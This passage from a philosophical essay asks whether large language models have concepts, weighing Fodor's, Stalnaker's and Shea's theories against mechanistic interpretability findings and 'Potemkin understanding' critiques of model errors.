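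But Fodor's account of *having* a concept isn't only about vehicles. He held that having the concept of a prime number means being able to think about prime numbers as such. McGinn, in *Fodor on Concept Possession*, objects that this makes a concept an ability after all, when it should be something more basic. Either way, finding an item in a network that responds to prime numbers wouldn't show that the network has the concept in Fodor's sense. We would also need to know that the network uses the item to think about prime numbers, and not about, say, a list of numbers that appeared together in its training data.

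Robert Stalnaker's theory makes the conclusion of the argument from distribution true but uninteresting. He takes the content of a belief to be the set of possible worlds in which the belief is true, and such a set isn't made of concepts. "Bachelors are unmarried men" and "unmarried men are unmarried men" are true in exactly the same worlds, so they have the same content, although only the first uses the concept of a bachelor. All content is then non-conceptual, including the content of a printed sentence. On this theory, we can still ask which states require concepts, but that question belongs to the state view.

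For Shea, concepts are a kind of plug-in device. They can combine freely in general reasoning, and each one also connects to special-purpose systems, such as those for imagining how things look or move. To work out whether a ladder will reach a window, someone might combine the relevant concepts in a thought and then use that thought to run a visual simulation. On this account, a concept needs the right connections, but it doesn't need its own neurons.

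In his contribution to *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea considers whether a system that couldn't "plug and play" in this way would lack concepts. He allows that a feature can be important to how people's concepts work without being necessary for having concepts. Language models might also have special-purpose systems already. If a model has learned how similar the colours are to one another, it may be able to run simulations in that similarity space, as a person does when imagining a slightly darker blue. Shea regards this as a hard theoretical and practical question, and notes that research on the inner workings of trained networks is still at an early stage.

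### Do language models have concepts?

Recent disagreements about language models partly repeat these older ones. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the recent disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. A prior question is whether language models use representations at all. A model that only looked up memorized answers would not need representations of any kind, conceptual or not. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that representations drive part of what language models do.

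*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses evidence about the models' internal workings to argue that they have a kind of understanding. It distinguishes several levels. At the lowest level, a model forms a feature that connects different appearances of the same thing. For example, one direction might respond both to pictures of a bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages. At higher levels, the model links features to represent facts about the world, or finds a principle that lets it work out facts it would otherwise have to memorize. The paper also finds that the models' understanding differs from ours in some respects.

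If concepts are mental items, this is a reasonable place to start looking for them. If they are abilities that meet the Generality Constraint, the lowest level isn't enough, because a feature could connect many appearances of a bridge and still be usable in only a few kinds of thought. Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, but notes that this knowledge may not be conceptual. Speakers can know a grammatical rule tacitly without having the concepts they would need to state it.

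Sceptics tend to look at the mistakes that models make. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a few questions are usually enough to show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Suppose people who are wrong about haiku either accept any three-line poem or expect lines of seven, five and seven syllables. Someone who accepts a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables and rejects one with three lines of five must then have the right rule, because people who make the first mistake would accept both poems and people who make the second would reject both.

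A model might give the right answers for a reason no person would have. For instance, it could accept poems with the correct syllable pattern and also every poem with exactly ten words. It would pass the same two questions and then make mistakes that surprise us, so a test that works for people can mislead us about models. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but the argument doesn't depend on how common they are. It does assume that we know the range of ways a person might misunderstand but not the range for a model, and the second part could change as researchers learn more about how models work.

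*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk abstract, suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural system, and that these patterns point to parts of human cognition that may be essential to what we mean by "concept". That could be right, but an unusual pattern of mistakes doesn't by itself rule out concepts. A person with an unusual brain injury might also make mistakes nobody had seen before, and we would want to know which abilities she had lost before saying that her concepts were gone.

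*From Found to Designed* (2026) argues that the features researchers recover from trained models fall far short of human concepts, which are structured, hierarchical and compositional. It recommends building concepts into models through training instead of searching for them afterwards. The comparison with human concepts is a fair criticism of lists of features, but it is less clear that it applies to the models themselves, which may combine features in ways the lists leave out.

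A model may also contain more than one kind of representation. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, argues against looking for a single vehicle or format. Some features are directions in activation space. Attention heads can also use relations between activations, so that a relation between two vehicles represents a relation between two things. Mallory adds that a relation between vehicles represents something only if the network has an operation that uses it. Other items, such as the numbers that some systems assign to tokens, are only labels, and their order means nothing. All of these can occur in one distributed network, so some of its states could have conceptual content while others don't.
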